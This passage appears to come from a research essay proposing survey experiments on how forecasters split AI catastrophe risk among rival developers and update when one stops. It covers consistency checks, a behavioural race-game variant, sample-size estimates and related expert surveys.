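People could reasonably expect Alder to test for longer after Cedar falls behind, because Alder might be watching Cedar or Congress might use the extra time to pass a law. To create a right answer, the description could state that each company sets its testing time only by the gap to its nearest rival, and that no new laws are coming. Alder's testing time should then stay the same in the constraint and lead groups, because Birch is still a month behind Alder. If more people in those groups than in the comparison group expect Alder to test for longer, the extra people are probably making the single-rival assumption.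 If this happens much more often when Cedar is Chinese than when it is American, they are probably treating China as the rival that matters.

The estimates can also contradict one another. Suppose a participant starts with the figures from the earlier example, 4% for Alder, 3% for Birch, 5% for Cedar and 11.5% combined, and then learns that Cedar has stopped for good. If the participant thinks nothing has changed at Alder or Birch, the combined risk can fall by at most Cedar's 5 points, to 6.5%. An answer of 5% would mean that some of the risk from Alder and Birch had disappeared without explanation. The question about who will be first is another check, because if Cedar's chance falls, someone else's must rise, an adjustment that participants in the murder-mystery experiments often forgot to make.

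One objection is that a stated rule turns the experiment into a test of careful reading. Real behaviour would be a better standard. Researchers could run a three-player version of Domingos and Han's race with people, remove one player halfway through some of the races, and ask forecasters to predict how often the other two will choose Unsafe. If the forecasters expect Unsafe choices to fall from 58% to 40% and they fall only to 55%, the forecasters have overestimated how much removing a player reduces unsafe play. This would still be a game for a £2 prize, but the forecasts could be scored against people's actual choices.

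If 30% of the comparison group and 50% of another group expected Alder to test for longer, the experiment would need about 93 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Five groups would require about 465 people, slightly more than answered Epoch AI's survey.

Nobody appears to have published such a test, though a company or an intelligence agency may have tried something similar in private. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports experts' views on how various events would affect the spread of advanced AI by 2035. More than 60% said that a government takeover of a leading lab, or a serious accident, would concentrate advanced AI in fewer hands, and more than 65% said that a major open-source release would spread it more widely. These answers concern who will have advanced AI, and they don't show how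 dangerous the experts think each developer is or how they expect its rivals to react.

For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated the chance that AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. The institute could ask the panelists to divide that estimate among developers, then give randomly chosen panelists news about one developer and see which of their estimates for the others change.
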